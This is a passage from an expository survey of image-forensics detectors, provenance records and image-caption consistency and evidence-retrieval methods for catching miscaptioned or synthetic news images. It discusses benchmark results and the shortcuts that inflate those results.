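Platforms routinely shrink and compress uploaded pictures. A screenshot creates a new file from what the screen displays, so it loses the original file's metadata and may blur or rescale the picture. Photographing a screen adds reflections, colour changes, the screen's texture and noise from a second camera. The new file's sensor fingerprint is genuine but belongs to that second camera.

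Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested how sharing images online and re-digitising them affects 17 detectors and 10 vision-language models. They sent 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images through messaging and social media services, including WhatsApp, Facebook and X, between two and six times each. Separately, they re-digitised the images, a quarter by each of four methods: scanning prints, photographing prints, photographing screens and photographing projections. The table gives hit rates, with false-alarm rates in brackets, both calculated from their results.

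| Detector | Original files | After sharing | After scanning or rephotographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 94% (4%) | 93% (5%) | 64% (4%) |
| AIDE | 79% (21%) | 75% (21%) | 76% (17%) |
| DNF | 91% (1%) | 91% (6%) | 0% (0%) |
| SAFE | 98% (12%) | 1% (1%) | 2% (1%) |
| GPT-4o | 96% (7%) | 79% (10%) | 69% (23%) |

SAFE had the highest hit rate on original files but was useless after sharing, when it flagged generated and real images at about the same low rate. DNF still worked on shared images but failed completely on scanned and rephotographed ones. AIDE was the most consistent but raised many false alarms throughout. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model that newer ones have since overtaken, had its hit rate fall and its false alarm rate rise. If a detector doesn't flag a screenshot or a photograph of a screen, that is therefore little evidence that the picture is real, unless someone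 has tested the detector on such pictures.

Training detectors on damaged images can help. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with images from 42 generators and 36 kinds of distortion, up to five applied in a row. Teams trained large models on deliberately degraded copies of images. The organisers still call poor robustness to such changes a "fundamental and persistent limitation" of existing detectors.

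Other recent work supports these findings. The best detector tested in *TextRich* (2026) had only limited robustness to JPEG compression on text-containing images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) found in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* that detectors with nearly perfect results on clean images did substantially worse after resizing, compression and screenshot-like distortion, and were often confident in their wrong answers. They also added changes designed to fool the detectors, so ordinary sharing doesn't account for the whole decline.

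### Why an image-only detector cannot judge a caption

Better detectors would solve many of these problems, but a detector that receives only the image cannot determine whether the caption is true. If one person posts an image with a true caption and another posts the same image with a false one, the detector gives the same output for both. If we treat flagged posts as false and unflagged posts as true, the detector will be right about one post and wrong about the other.

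Now take a test in which each of N images appears once with a true caption and once with a false one. If the detector flags k of the images, it flags k of the N false posts and k of the N true posts. Its hit rate and its false-alarm rate are both k/N. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of sound posts that the detector correctly leaves alone:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (k/N + 1 − k/N) = ½.

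Suppose 100 images each appear in two posts, one with a true caption and one with a false caption, and 20 of the images are edited. (An edited image can have a true caption, for example one that describes the edit.) A perfect detector of edits flags only those 20 images. It correctly classifies the 20 false posts it flags and the 80 true posts it doesn't flag, for a total of 100 out of 200. A detector that flags 50 images at random also classifies 100 posts correctly, 50 of them false and 50 true. A detector that never flags anything gets the same total by classifying every post as true.

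A confidence score works no better than a yes or no, because both posts use the same image and so get the same score. F1 can hide this problem. Precision is 50% for any detector that flags at least one image, so F1 depends only on how many images it flags. F1 is 29% for the perfect detector of edits and 67% for a program that flags everything. Some benchmarks for caption checks do pair each image with both a true and a false caption.

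The argument requires the caption to be outside the image. If the false claim is text laid over the photograph, the true and false versions are different images, and a program that can read might tell them apart, but it would do so by understanding the claim, not by finding traces of editing. Forensic evidence is also directly relevant to claims about how a file was made. When an X account accused *The New York Times* of publishing an AI-generated picture of crowds in Tehran, a reliable detector could have helped refute the accusation, though someone would still have had to compare the detector's output with what the account claimed.

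On a real news feed, edited and synthetic images may accompany false claims more often than true ones, in which case a detector of such images can tell false posts from true ones with better than 50% accuracy. If 30% of false posts and no true posts used these images, a perfect detector would flag only those posts, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. It would miss every out-of-context image, since those are authentic by definition. Traces of generation also don't show whether a scene is possible, which is a separate question from how well forensic detectors score on images of impossible scenes.

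### Adding a deepfake detector to a fact-checking system

Even if a detector can't judge a caption on its own, it might still be useful as one piece of evidence among several. Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues tested this in *Fact or Fake?* (2026) on two collections of images paired with text, both described in *Can LLMs Improve Multimodal Fact-Checking by Asking Relevant Questions?* (2024). MMFakeBench has 11,000 pairs, which include false text, misleading images and mismatches between image and text. DGM4 has 230,000 pairs based on news photographs, some with swapped faces or altered expressions, and some with replaced or reworded text.

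Sagar and colleagues compared three approaches:

- Five detectors that received only the image.
- A fact-checking system built on a language model that could search the web, identify people and dates, and inspect the image. It gathered evidence on the text and the image separately. Two copies of a model, one sceptical and one supportive, then debated the evidence before another model decided.
- The same system with a deepfake detector's output and confidence added to the evidence.

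| Approach | MMFakeBench accuracy | MMFakeBench F1 | DGM4 accuracy | DGM4 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five detectors alone (range) | 26–79% | 25–53% | 45–51% | 33–49% |
| Fact-checking system | 82% | 81% | 55% | 55% |
| Fact-checking system with detector | 76% | 74% | 51% | 51% |

Adding the detector lowered the system's F1 by 7 points on MMFakeBench and by 4 on DGM4, and it increased both missed falsehoods and false alarms.

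On their own, the detectors score close to what the 50% argument predicts, even though neither collection pairs every image with both a true and a false caption. The printed precision, recall and F1 values are consistent with each other only if they are averages over the real and fake classes. Recall averaged this way is balanced accuracy, which was 49–53% on MMFakeBench and 49–50% on DGM4. FatFormer's balanced accuracy on MMFakeBench was 53% despite an accuracy of 79%, so it must have done well on the larger class and badly on the smaller one.

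The detector helped the system correctly reject a post claiming that humans can now interpret the humming of giraffes. It flagged the picture as manipulated, and a web search found nothing to support the claim. Another post's picture supposedly showed Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, answering questions in parliament. The detector gave the picture a probability of 1.000 of being real, and a search confirmed that she had taken part in such sessions. The system accepted the post, which the collection labels as fake. In a third case, which Sagar and colleagues trace step by step, someone had swapped a face so well that the detector confidently classified the image as real. The system then stopped examining the picture early, and both sides of the debate cited the detector's result.

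These failures came from edits that the detector missed, so a better detector might have helped, especially on DGM4, where many of the images are altered. On MMFakeBench, most of the false posts had nothing for a detector to find, because the falsehood was in the text or in how it matched the image. The study shows that a weak detector can do more harm than good when a system treats "no trace of editing" as support for the caption, but not that forensic evidence always harms fact-checking. The fact-checking system could already inspect images for signs of manipulation, so the experiment measured what a detector added to that inspection.

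### Signed records and watermarks

Forensic tools try to reconstruct a file's history afterwards. The alternative is to record that history as it happens. Under C2PA, the main standard for this, a camera or program attaches a signed record called a manifest to the file. It first computes a short code from the file's contents, then uses a secret digital key to sign the code and a description of what it did. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that neither the record nor the picture has changed since. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry.

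A watermark instead hides a signal in the pixels, where viewers can't see it but a compatible program can find it. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI uses both methods for its GPT Image 2.5 generator.

A valid manifest shows which key signed the file and what the signer recorded about how it was made and edited. A recovered watermark is good evidence that a particular generator was involved. Either can expose a synthetic picture presented as a photograph, but the absence of both proves very little. Wu and colleagues note that converting a file, taking a screenshot or uploading it to a platform can remove the manifest. Watermarks avoid that weakness, but attackers can try to erase them, and the NTIRE contest included such attacks among its distortions. People can also run some generators on their own computers, where no company can ensure the output is marked.

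Neither method can show whether a caption is true. A manifest for the Marina Bay Sands photograph could correctly confirm that a camera took it and nobody edited it, which might make the false claim about Kenya look more trustworthy.

The best reply is that a manifest can include a time and place of capture signed by the camera, as well as a history of edits, and these can contradict a caption. A signed location would have shown that the supposed Kenyan hotel was in Singapore, and a signed date of September 2023 would have shown that the Houthi parade photograph was old when someone posted it in 2025. This doesn't conflict with the 50% argument, because the check uses the caption and a trusted record as well as the image.

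A signed record of when and where a photograph was taken would expose only some false captions. It would not expose a caption that misidentifies a person or describes a celebration as a riot. Many posts also don't state a date. "Yemen is READY!" only implies that the parade is recent, so a program would have to infer that before it could compare dates. Photographers in dangerous places may have good reason to withhold their location, and most old photographs have no signed record.

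The recorded date and place also have to be trustworthy. A signature proves that nobody changed the recorded time afterwards, but the camera's clock may have been wrong. If someone uses a camera that signs its files to photograph an old picture on a screen, the new file gets a valid signature with the date of the new photograph.

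## Comparing an image with its caption

A consistency check tests whether an image and its caption fit each other, without using outside evidence. Because it takes the caption as input, it can pass a photograph with a true caption and fail the same photograph with a false one, so the 50% argument against image-only detectors doesn't apply. The check works best when the image visibly contradicts the caption, but many false captions are consistent with what the image shows.

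### From two vectors to a verdict

The simplest method encodes the image and the caption with a model such as CLIP, calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors and flags the pair if the similarity is below a threshold τ. With τ = 0.5, a pair that scores 0.96 passes and one that scores 0 is flagged.

Choosing the threshold τ requires trying values on labelled pairs, and raising it increases both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach point out in *NewsCLIPpings* (2021) that news captions often name people or things the photograph doesn't show, which makes false alarms likely.

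A single score also discards most of the information in the two vectors, whereas a trained classifier can use all of it. *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector called LAMAR, which uses CLIP vectors of 768 numbers each for the picture and the caption. LAMAR feeds the two vectors, their sum, their difference and their entry-by-entry product into a small neural network, which outputs a verdict. If both vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity is the sum of the product's entries, all weighted equally. The network can learn to give some of those entries more weight than others.

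LAMAR has a second network that takes the photograph and the posted caption and predicts the vector of the photograph's original, truthful caption. A large gap between the predicted vector and the posted caption's vector suggests that the posted caption is false. On photographs that had circulated with false captions, this step raised accuracy from 62.7% to 66.0%.

### A flood in the wrong year

*SAFE-MR* (2026), a paper on detecting rumours that combine images and text, gives the example of a genuine flood photograph with a false place and date. The mismatch is even harder to detect if the place is right. Suppose someone posts a 2021 photograph of a flooded city centre with the caption "The city centre under water, 2025". The caption matches the picture except for the year, which can't be determined from the picture.

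Now suppose that the street really did flood again in 2025, and someone photographed it from the same spot. The caption is true of the new photograph. Let v₁ and v₂ be the vectors of the old and new photographs and t the vector of the caption, all with length 1. The difference between the two similarity scores is

v₁ · t − v₂ · t = (v₁ − v₂) · t,

which cannot be larger than the distance between v₁ and v₂. Photographs that look alike tend to have similar vectors. If these two are 0.02 apart, their scores differ by at most 0.02, and the false pair may well have the higher score. A threshold that passes the true pair will therefore usually pass the false one as well.

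A trained classifier has the same difficulty unless the picture contains a clue to its date, such as a building that opened in 2023. A large vision-language model might recognise a famous photograph from its training data, but it would then be using outside knowledge as well as comparing the picture with the caption. *SAFE-MR* distinguishes between an image that concerns the same topic as a text and one that supports the text's specific claim, but a similarity score measures only whether the topics match.

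### Comparing two captions of one picture

A second caption can give information that the picture doesn't show, such as when it was taken. If one website dates the flood photograph to 2021 and another to 2025, at least one of the dates is wrong.

Aneja, Bregler and Nießner (2023), in *COSMOS*, built a program that takes a picture and two captions and works as follows:

1. An object detector marks up to ten regions of the picture.
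2. For each caption, the program finds the region whose vector has the largest dot product with the caption's vector.
3. It divides the area that the two chosen regions share by the total area they cover. Two regions of 100 squares each that share 80 squares have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67.
4. A language model scores how similar the two captions are in meaning, from 0 to 1.

The program flags the picture if the overlap is above 0.5 and the similarity in meaning is below 0.5, so the two captions have to be about the same thing but say something different about it. The overlap rule is meant to prevent false alarms when two accurate captions describe different parts of a photograph, such as a giraffe and the woman next to it.

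Training required no examples of misinformation. The program learned to match pictures with their own captions rather than with random captions from other pictures. On a test set of 1,700 pictures, half of them out of context, the program was right 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a language model that received only the captions.

The program doesn't identify which caption is false, and it will accept two false captions that agree with each other. It would probably also miss the mismatch in the flood example, because two captions that differ only in the year are very similar.

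*MultiCaption* (Frade, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) covers contradictions between captions, where two claims cannot both be true of the same image or video. In one example, the Italian navy released a picture of a migrant boat sinking off Libya in 2016, and people later shared it as a picture of a 2023 disaster off Greece.

The collection has 11,088 pairs of claims in 64 languages, which Frade and colleagues drew from fact checks. Many contradictory pairs combine a false claim with a fact-checking headline that gives the picture's true context. The researchers excluded headlines that only denied the claim, since a program could identify those by their wording. People checked some of the labels, but GPT-5 assigned about two-thirds of the "contradictory" ones. When the researchers compared its choices with human labels, 88.7% of the pairs it accepted were valid.

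The programs received only the claims, not the pictures. After training on the collection, a version of the language model Mistral reached an F1 of 0.912 on the test split of 4,920 pairs. Before training, it reached 0.725 when working from English translations. Another model, Gemma, had an F1 of 0.658 before training, but it flagged every pair and so could not distinguish between them.

Contradiction between captions is a better test than similarity for a wrong date, but it doesn't show which caption is wrong. Frade and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the wrong one requires the picture's true context. Someone also has to find a second caption, because a new false post doesn't come with one.

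### How researchers build test sets

Researchers need thousands of false pairs to train and test a consistency check, more than fact-checkers produce. Giving photographs random captions would supply enough pairs but makes the task too easy. When Luo and colleagues gave CLIP a news caption, the correct photograph and four random ones, it chose correctly 97% of the time.

They therefore built NewsCLIPpings, a collection of nearly a million pairs, by looking for wrong photographs that were similar to the right ones. The photographs and captions came from the *Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*. For each caption, a program looked for one of the following:

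- The photograph that best matched the caption according to CLIP.
- The photograph whose own caption was most similar.
- A photograph of the same person in a different setting.
- A photograph of the same kind of scene.

For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, these methods found images of a flood in New York, the president of a Japanese company and a highway in Chile destroyed by an earthquake.

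Luo and colleagues then removed the easiest cases until the wrong photograph's CLIP score was at least as high as the right one's in half of those that remained. Choosing the photograph with the higher score is therefore correct only 50% of the time. Every caption also appears once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so it's impossible to tell from the text alone whether the photograph is the right one.

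They trained CLIP-based classifiers and tested them on a split that mixes the four kinds of mismatch equally. They also asked five people to judge each of 200 pairs from the same mix without using a search engine.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP classifier, trained on the mixed split | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| CLIP classifier, trained on all the data | 56% | 24% | 66% |
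| People | 35% | 4% | 66% |

People were about as accurate as the better classifier but made different mistakes. They accepted nearly all the true pairs and most of the false ones. All five people accepted the same 31 of the 100 false pairs. Luo and colleagues estimate that someone who knew who was in the picture or recognised other clues to its context could have identified about two-thirds of those as false.

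NewsCLIPpings contains almost no real misinformation, because a program chose the mismatches. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) instead uses 338 fact checks by Snopes and Reuters, each of which supplied a photograph with a true caption and a false one. One photograph, taken in June 2020, showed a collapsed railway bridge in Murmansk, Russia, and was falsely linked to the war in Ukraine in 2022. For most of the true captions, the researchers also used Google to find a similar but wrong photograph. For the Murmansk caption, they chose a photograph of a collapsed bridge in Chile.

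The resulting 1,000 pairs consist of 338 true pairs, 338 with a false caption and 324 with a wrong photograph. *VERITE* calls the pairs with a false caption "miscaptioned" and only those with a wrong photograph "out-of-context". Under the definition used here, both groups are out-of-context images, and the miscaptioned group is closer to what people post.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call their design "modality balancing". Each original photograph appears with a true and a false caption, and nearly every true caption appears with a right and a wrong photograph. This prevents a program from recognising miscaptioned pairs from the photograph alone or wrong photographs from the caption alone. But each false caption appears only once, so its wording could still reveal that it is false. To reduce this risk, the researchers removed words such as "supposedly" and rewrote the false captions to resemble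 the true ones. The wrong photographs also appear only once, and all came from a Google search.

Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested LAMAR and three older detectors on both collections without web evidence. The table gives each detector's accuracy, and guessing would score about 50% in every column.

| Detector | NewsCLIPpings test split | VERITE, wrong photograph | VERITE, false caption |
|---|---|---|---|
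| DT-Transformer | 79.7% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| RED-DOT | 81.5% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| AITR | 84.1% | 74.1% | 62.9% |
| LAMAR | 84.7% | 76.3% | 66.0% |

(For the last column, the detectors trained on false captions that a vision-language model had written. For the other two, they trained on NewsCLIPpings.)

Every detector did worst on the false captions that had actually circulated. A false caption may change only a name, place or date, while a wrong photograph often differs from the right one in several visible ways. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that detectors with higher scores on machine-written false captions were, if anything, slightly worse on those that had circulated. The correlation was weak, but it suggests that progress on artificial test sets can be misleading.

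### When the text alone gives the answer

A program can also score well on a test of image-caption pairs without comparing the image with the caption. *VERITE* reports this for two older collections. On one built from Twitter posts, a classifier that received only the image was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the better of two versions that also received the text. Many of the images were edited, so the text mattered little. The training data also had only 410 different images, with thousands of tweets about them.

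On the COSMOS test set, classifiers can rely on the text instead of comparing it with the picture. A text-only classifier reached 72.6%, while two versions that also received the picture reached 66.9% and 61.8%. Frade and colleagues found that 56% of the out-of-context examples in COSMOS contain wording typical of a denial. In a sample of 200 pairs, Papadopoulos and colleagues judged that 41% were false claims with a loosely related picture. A program could assess these claims without using the picture.

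*NEPOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) is a Nepali-English collection of 545 images, mostly from fact-checking organisations, each paired with a true and a false caption. The best model given both image and text reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the true and false classes) of 94.56% on the test split. A model given only the text scored slightly higher, at 94.65%.

Most of this came from punctuation. In the collection, 97.8% of true captions end in a full stop or its Nepali equivalent, the danda, but only 10.8% of false captions do. A program that flagged only the captions without either mark would classify about 93.5% of all captions correctly. True captions were also usually longer. When Khatiwada removed the punctuation and retrained the models, the text-only score fell to 73.90% and the score with images fell to 72.58%.

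Khatiwada also swapped the test images between pairs and replaced them with black rectangles. At most one of the model's 228 answers changed. This shows that the model had learned to ignore the images, not that images are useless for the task. Khatiwada recommends always reporting a text-only model's score on such a test, which would have exposed the problem in COSMOS too.

### Marking the misleading words

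A check is more useful to a fact-checker if it shows which part of the caption is wrong. *MiD-VLM* (Prasad and Chakravarthi, 2026) trains a vision-language model to do this using DGM4+, which adds about 5,000 image-caption pairs to DGM4. In some of the false pairs, the caption tells a substantially different story. In others, it changes descriptive details but keeps the main event.

MiD-VLM uses SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP, to produce one vector for the image and one for the caption, and DINOv2 to produce a second vector for the image. A small network combines the three vectors and passes the result to Qwen2-VL-7B, a general vision-language model. Prasad and Chakravarthi adjusted only about 0.12% of that model's 8.3 billion parameters, in around six minutes. The system predicts whether the pair is authentic and what kind of change someone made. It also scores up to 64 pieces of the caption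 and marks those that score above 0.3.

On the DGM4+ validation split, the system distinguished authentic pairs from false ones with an F1 of 0.9679 and an accuracy of 96.13%. The paper reports 750 pairs for this split in one place and 700 in another, but on either count a program that labeled every pair false would have an F1 below 0.8.

The result is strong but probably a little optimistic, because Prasad and Chakravarthi used the same validation split to decide when to stop training and to measure the result, and the labels of the separate test split were not public. They also don't report a text-only score, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on comparing the caption with the picture.

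Finding the misleading words was harder. The system marked no words in 207 of the 446 false pairs (46%), so a fact-checker would often learn that something was wrong with a caption but not which words were misleading.

### Unfamiliar news

A detector learns from the news in its training data, but later false captions may concern different kinds of events or come from different sources. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training*, measured the effect of a change in source by dividing NewsCLIPpings by news outlet. They trained a detector on labelled image-caption pairs from two outlets and tested it on a third, also giving it unlabelled pairs from the third outlet so that it could adapt.

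| Outlet in the test | Accuracy with labels from two other outlets | Accuracy with labels from all four outlets |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | 72.3% | 74.9% |
| *Guardian* | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| *USA Today* | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| *Washington Post* | 79.0% | 80.7% |

The loss was only 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points, but it grew when the training data was narrower. A detector trained with labels only from the BBC correctly classified 76.0% of the *USA Today* pairs, 8.5 points below the version trained with labels from all four outlets. The method also needs unlabelled examples of the new material, which may not exist in the first hours of a crisis.

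This is a mild test of unfamiliar news, because all four outlets are large, English-language news organisations and the same program created the false pairs for each. A change in the kind of falsehood can affect accuracy much more. Prasad and Chakravarthi cite results in which the accuracy of HAMMER, a detector designed for DGM4, fell from 93% on that collection to 19% on DGM4+.

### Captions written to fit the picture

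Someone who wants to mislead can also write a caption that deliberately agrees with everything in the photograph. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through Deception*, created a collection of such captions, called DeceptionDecoded. They started with 2,000 news photographs with captions and articles, and had GPT-4o rewrite each caption in three ways: accurately, with a subtle distortion and with a serious one. (Another half of the collection keeps the captions and replaces the photographs with generated ones.)

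One photograph shows a lorry fire that closed part of the M6 motorway in England. The subtle version of its rewritten caption adds that the fire was "suspected to be an act of sabotage", and the serious version calls it a terrorist attack. Both fit a picture of a burning lorry. In a sample of 120 rewritten captions, people's judgements of whether a caption was misleading matched the intended label 99.2% of the time.

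Wu and colleagues then tested 14 vision-language models. The models received the original news article as well as the photograph and caption, which is more information than an ordinary consistency check provides. The table shows the results for five of the models when they were told to look for inconsistencies.

| Model | Hit rate, subtle | Hit rate, serious | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
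| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.5% | 94.6% | 22.0% |
| o4-mini | 72.4% | 94.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 93.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.2% | 15.7% | 0.3% |

The stronger models caught most of the subtle distortions but also raised some false alarms, while the weaker ones accepted nearly everything. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied too much on whether the picture and caption seemed to match, and on whether the caption read like professional news. Newer models have since surpassed all of those tested and would probably do better.

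A model given the article could at least detect that the article didn't mention sabotage. From the photograph and caption alone, it couldn't tell that the claim of sabotage was unsupported, because a burning lorry looks much the same whether or not someone set fire to it deliberately.

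## Finding the original context of an image

An evidence check compares a claim about an image with pages or pictures from outside the post. It can settle cases that a consistency check can't. For example, a news page that published the flood photograph in 2021 would prove the 2025 caption wrong. The hard part is finding that page and telling it apart from pages about other floods.

Fact-checkers find an image's original context mainly through reverse image search. The user submits a picture instead of words, and the search engine returns web pages that contain all or part of that picture. It can find only pictures in its index, the catalogue of pages it has already visited. *Image, Tell me your story!* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) collected fact checks of 1,676 images by organisations in India, Kenya and South Sudan. Of these fact checks, 86% explicitly mentioned reverse image search,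 while about 2% each mentioned keyword searches and working out the location from clues in the picture.

### Five questions about a picture

Tonglet and colleagues turned these fact checks into a collection called 5Pils. It takes its name from the "5 Pillars", a framework that journalists use to verify images:

- Provenance: was the image used before?
- Source: who took or created it?
- Date: when was it taken?
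- Location: where was it taken?
- Motivation: why was it taken?

One post claimed that a photograph showed an Indian plane evacuating people from Kabul in 2021, but fact-checkers found that it was taken in 2013 in an American plane in the Philippines. Fact-checkers usually start with a picture's provenance, because they can often use an earlier copy to establish other facts, such as when and where the picture was taken.

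Tonglet and colleagues also tested how well a program could answer the questions. It ran each picture through Google's reverse image search and gave the three most relevant pages to a language model. Some versions also gave the model the picture. An answer that missed the true date by d years scored 1/(1 + d), so an error of one year scored 0.5. The best version averaged 0.394. No version dated more than 7.6% of the pictures exactly, or more than 19.8% when only the year had to be right.

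When the researchers checked GPT-4's answers for 100 images by hand, 32% were at least partly correct. In another 20%, GPT-4 rightly answered that it didn't have enough information. Irrelevant pages led to wrong answers in 18% of cases, and OpenAI's content filter blocked 14%, mainly for pictures of conflict and violence. Newer models would probably make better use of the pages they are given, but they would still need relevant ones.

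### From search results to a verdict

An automatic evidence check usually works as follows:

1. It searches for copies of the picture, and often for other pictures that match the caption.
2. It filters or ranks the results.
3. It extracts the date, place, people and event from them.
4. It compares these facts with the caption.
5. It gives a verdict and, in some systems, an explanation.

*COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) extracts facts about a picture before judging its caption. The system collects captions of matching pictures on the web, looks for Wikipedia entries that resemble the picture, and has a vision-language model describe what is visible. The language model Llama 3 then uses this material to fill in seven items: source, date, location, motivation, people, things and event. If the date or location is missing, the system writes up to three questions that might help find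 it and looks for the answers in Wikipedia. For example, a picture of a known person at a known event can often be dated this way. Finally, a model compares the completed list with the caption.

The list can also help people spot the next false caption for the same picture. In a small experiment, six students judged 90 new captions for 30 pictures. By majority vote, the three students who received COVE's list went from 34% correct to 86%, and the three who received explanations from an older system, SNIFFER, went from 39% to 60%. SNIFFER's explanations often covered only what was wrong with the earlier false caption, while COVE's list might include a date that caption didn't mention. The experiment used only pictures for which the systems had already detected a false caption, so the lists were probably more accurate than usual.

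*SNIFFER* (Qi, Yan and colleagues, 2024) checks captions in two ways. It compares the picture with the caption, using names that a Google service suggests for the people and things shown. It also checks whether text from web pages containing the picture supports the caption. A language model then combines both results and writes an explanation. In one test, a caption about Jeffrey E. Thompson came with a photograph of a different man. GPT-4V detected the mismatch but wrongly identified the man as Vincent C. Gray, whom the caption also mentioned. SNIFFER correctly identified him as Harry Thomas Jr., the subject of the pages it had found.

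*E2LVLM* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on filtering the search results. It uses the vision-language model Qwen2-VL to choose the most relevant text and rewrite it as a coherent description. It also retrieves the picture that best matches the caption. A trained version of the same model then gives a verdict and an explanation. On NewsCLIPpings, choosing one text raised accuracy from 83.0% to 87.7%, rewriting it raised accuracy to 88.5%, and training on explanations raised it to 89.9%.

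Another check looks for reference pictures of whatever the text mentions, rather than copies of the posted picture. In *Verifying Cross-modal Entity Consistency in News using Vision-language Models*, Tahmasebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) extracted the people, places and events named in news articles and collected pictures of each from search engines and Wikidata. A model compared the news photograph with each reference picture, and its majority answer determined whether the photograph showed that person, place or event. Reference pictures improved accuracy for people and events.

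This method can work for a photograph that has never appeared online, if the person in it is well known. But it is only weak evidence of deception when someone or something named in the text doesn't appear in the photograph. In one of the collections, annotators found only 1,705 of 7,263 named people, places and events in the accompanying photographs. Without reference pictures, one model's accuracy on events ranged from 59% to 87% depending on how the researchers worded the question.

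### Constructed pairs and real false captions

SNIFFER was right 88.4% of the time on NewsCLIPpings, whose false image-caption pairs are constructed. E2LVLM was right 89.9% of the time, flagging 90.3% of the false pairs and wrongly flagging 10.6% of the true ones. On VERITE's wrong-photograph test, which also uses constructed pairs, E2LVLM scored 74.4% and SNIFFER 74.0%.

To test systems on false captions that had actually circulated, Tonglet and colleagues created 5Pils-OOC from 624 of the fact-checked pictures. Each picture appears once with its false caption and once with an accurate caption that GPT-4 wrote from the fact check. The table compares COVE, using Llama 3 for the verdict, with SNIFFER and two trained classifiers, RED-DOT and AITR. All four systems used the same search results.

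| System | Accuracy, NewsCLIPpings | Accuracy, 5Pils-OOC | Hit rate, 5Pils-OOC | False-alarm rate, 5Pils-OOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 90.3% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 57.2% |
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% | 26.1% | 13.6% |
| COVE | 86.7% | 58.2% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| COVE, given the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% | 92.1% | 0.3% |

Random guessing would score 50% on either collection. COVE did best on the real-world false captions, but only slightly. It caught a large share of them because it flagged most captions, including two-thirds of the accurate ones. SNIFFER wrongly flagged fewer accurate captions but missed about three-quarters of the false ones.

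When Llama 3 was given the true date, place and other facts (last row), it nearly always reached the right verdict. Its false-alarm rate of 0.3% is artificially low because GPT-4 wrote the accurate captions from those same facts, but this doesn't affect the hit rate of 92.1%. COVE's main difficulty was finding the facts. On the same kind of scale as before, its dates scored 41.5% on NewsCLIPpings and 7.0% on 5Pils-OOC.

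Some of this gap comes from the pictures in 5Pils-OOC. Most are from East Africa and South Asia, and the pages about them include texts in Amharic, Arabic, Hindi and Telugu. Every system also received only the titles of the pages, to keep the comparison fair. This left out publication dates, which are often the best evidence that a photograph has been recycled.

### What simple similarity scores reveal about the tests

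*Similarity over Factuality* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) showed that a much simpler method could match the elaborate systems on NewsCLIPpings. Its detector, MUSE, uses the caption to search for images and the image to search for text, and keeps the closest match from each search. Together with the posted image and caption, these make four items, or six possible pairs. MUSE calculates the cosine similarity of each pair with CLIP and gives the six numbers to a conventional classifier.

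The classifier can be as simple as a decision tree, which compares the numbers with thresholds one at a time. The tree was right 88.4% of the time, the same as SNIFFER. A random forest, which combines many such trees, reached 90.2% and still did well after training on only 710 examples.

This works because the true image-caption pairs appeared in four large news outlets, so a search for the caption often finds the original article with the same photograph. The median similarity between the posted picture and the retrieved one was 0.91 for true pairs and 0.69 for false ones. A program can therefore do well by accepting a pair whenever the search finds nearly the same picture, without establishing what the picture shows.

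COVE has rules of this kind. If a search for the caption finds those exact words under a clearly different picture, COVE flags the pair immediately. On a sample of NewsCLIPpings, such rules identified 35.5% of the false pairs before the system had worked out any date or place. The trained classifiers, RED-DOT and AITR, had learned a cruder shortcut. They flagged a 5Pils-OOC pair whenever the search for its picture returned any web captions.

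MUSE's shortcut fails on false captions that have circulated. On VERITE, it was 80.5% accurate at telling true image-caption pairs from pairs with the wrong photograph, but only 51.2% accurate at telling them from pairs with these false captions. It flagged 12.4% of the false captions and 10.1% of the true pairs. The retrieved text was more similar to the false captions than to the true ones (median similarity 0.46 versus 0.32). This may be because a search for a viral picture finds pages that repeat or discuss the false claim.

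A high score on NewsCLIPpings is therefore weak evidence that a system can investigate a picture. The system may have learned to recognise image-caption pairs that a newspaper has already published, which is little help when a post's caption, true or false, has never appeared elsewhere. Papadopoulos and colleagues recommend also testing on annotated real cases and including false captions that change a name, date or place.

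### Agents that choose their own searches

The systems above follow a fixed sequence of steps. In an agent, a model chooses each next step, so it can run a new search or look at part of the picture again after reading a page. Not every agent looks for the original picture. The one in *Agentic Mixed-Source Multi-Modal Misinformation Detection with Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses Wikipedia as its web source, to look up people and things named in the text.

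In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can run reverse image searches and ordinary web searches, read pages and compare pictures. It can take up to 24 actions before it has to decide whether the facts support or refute the scene. It can catch a picture whose visible content, including any text, conflicts with the facts, but it doesn't receive a caption, so it can't catch a real photograph of a Houthi parade posted with the wrong date.

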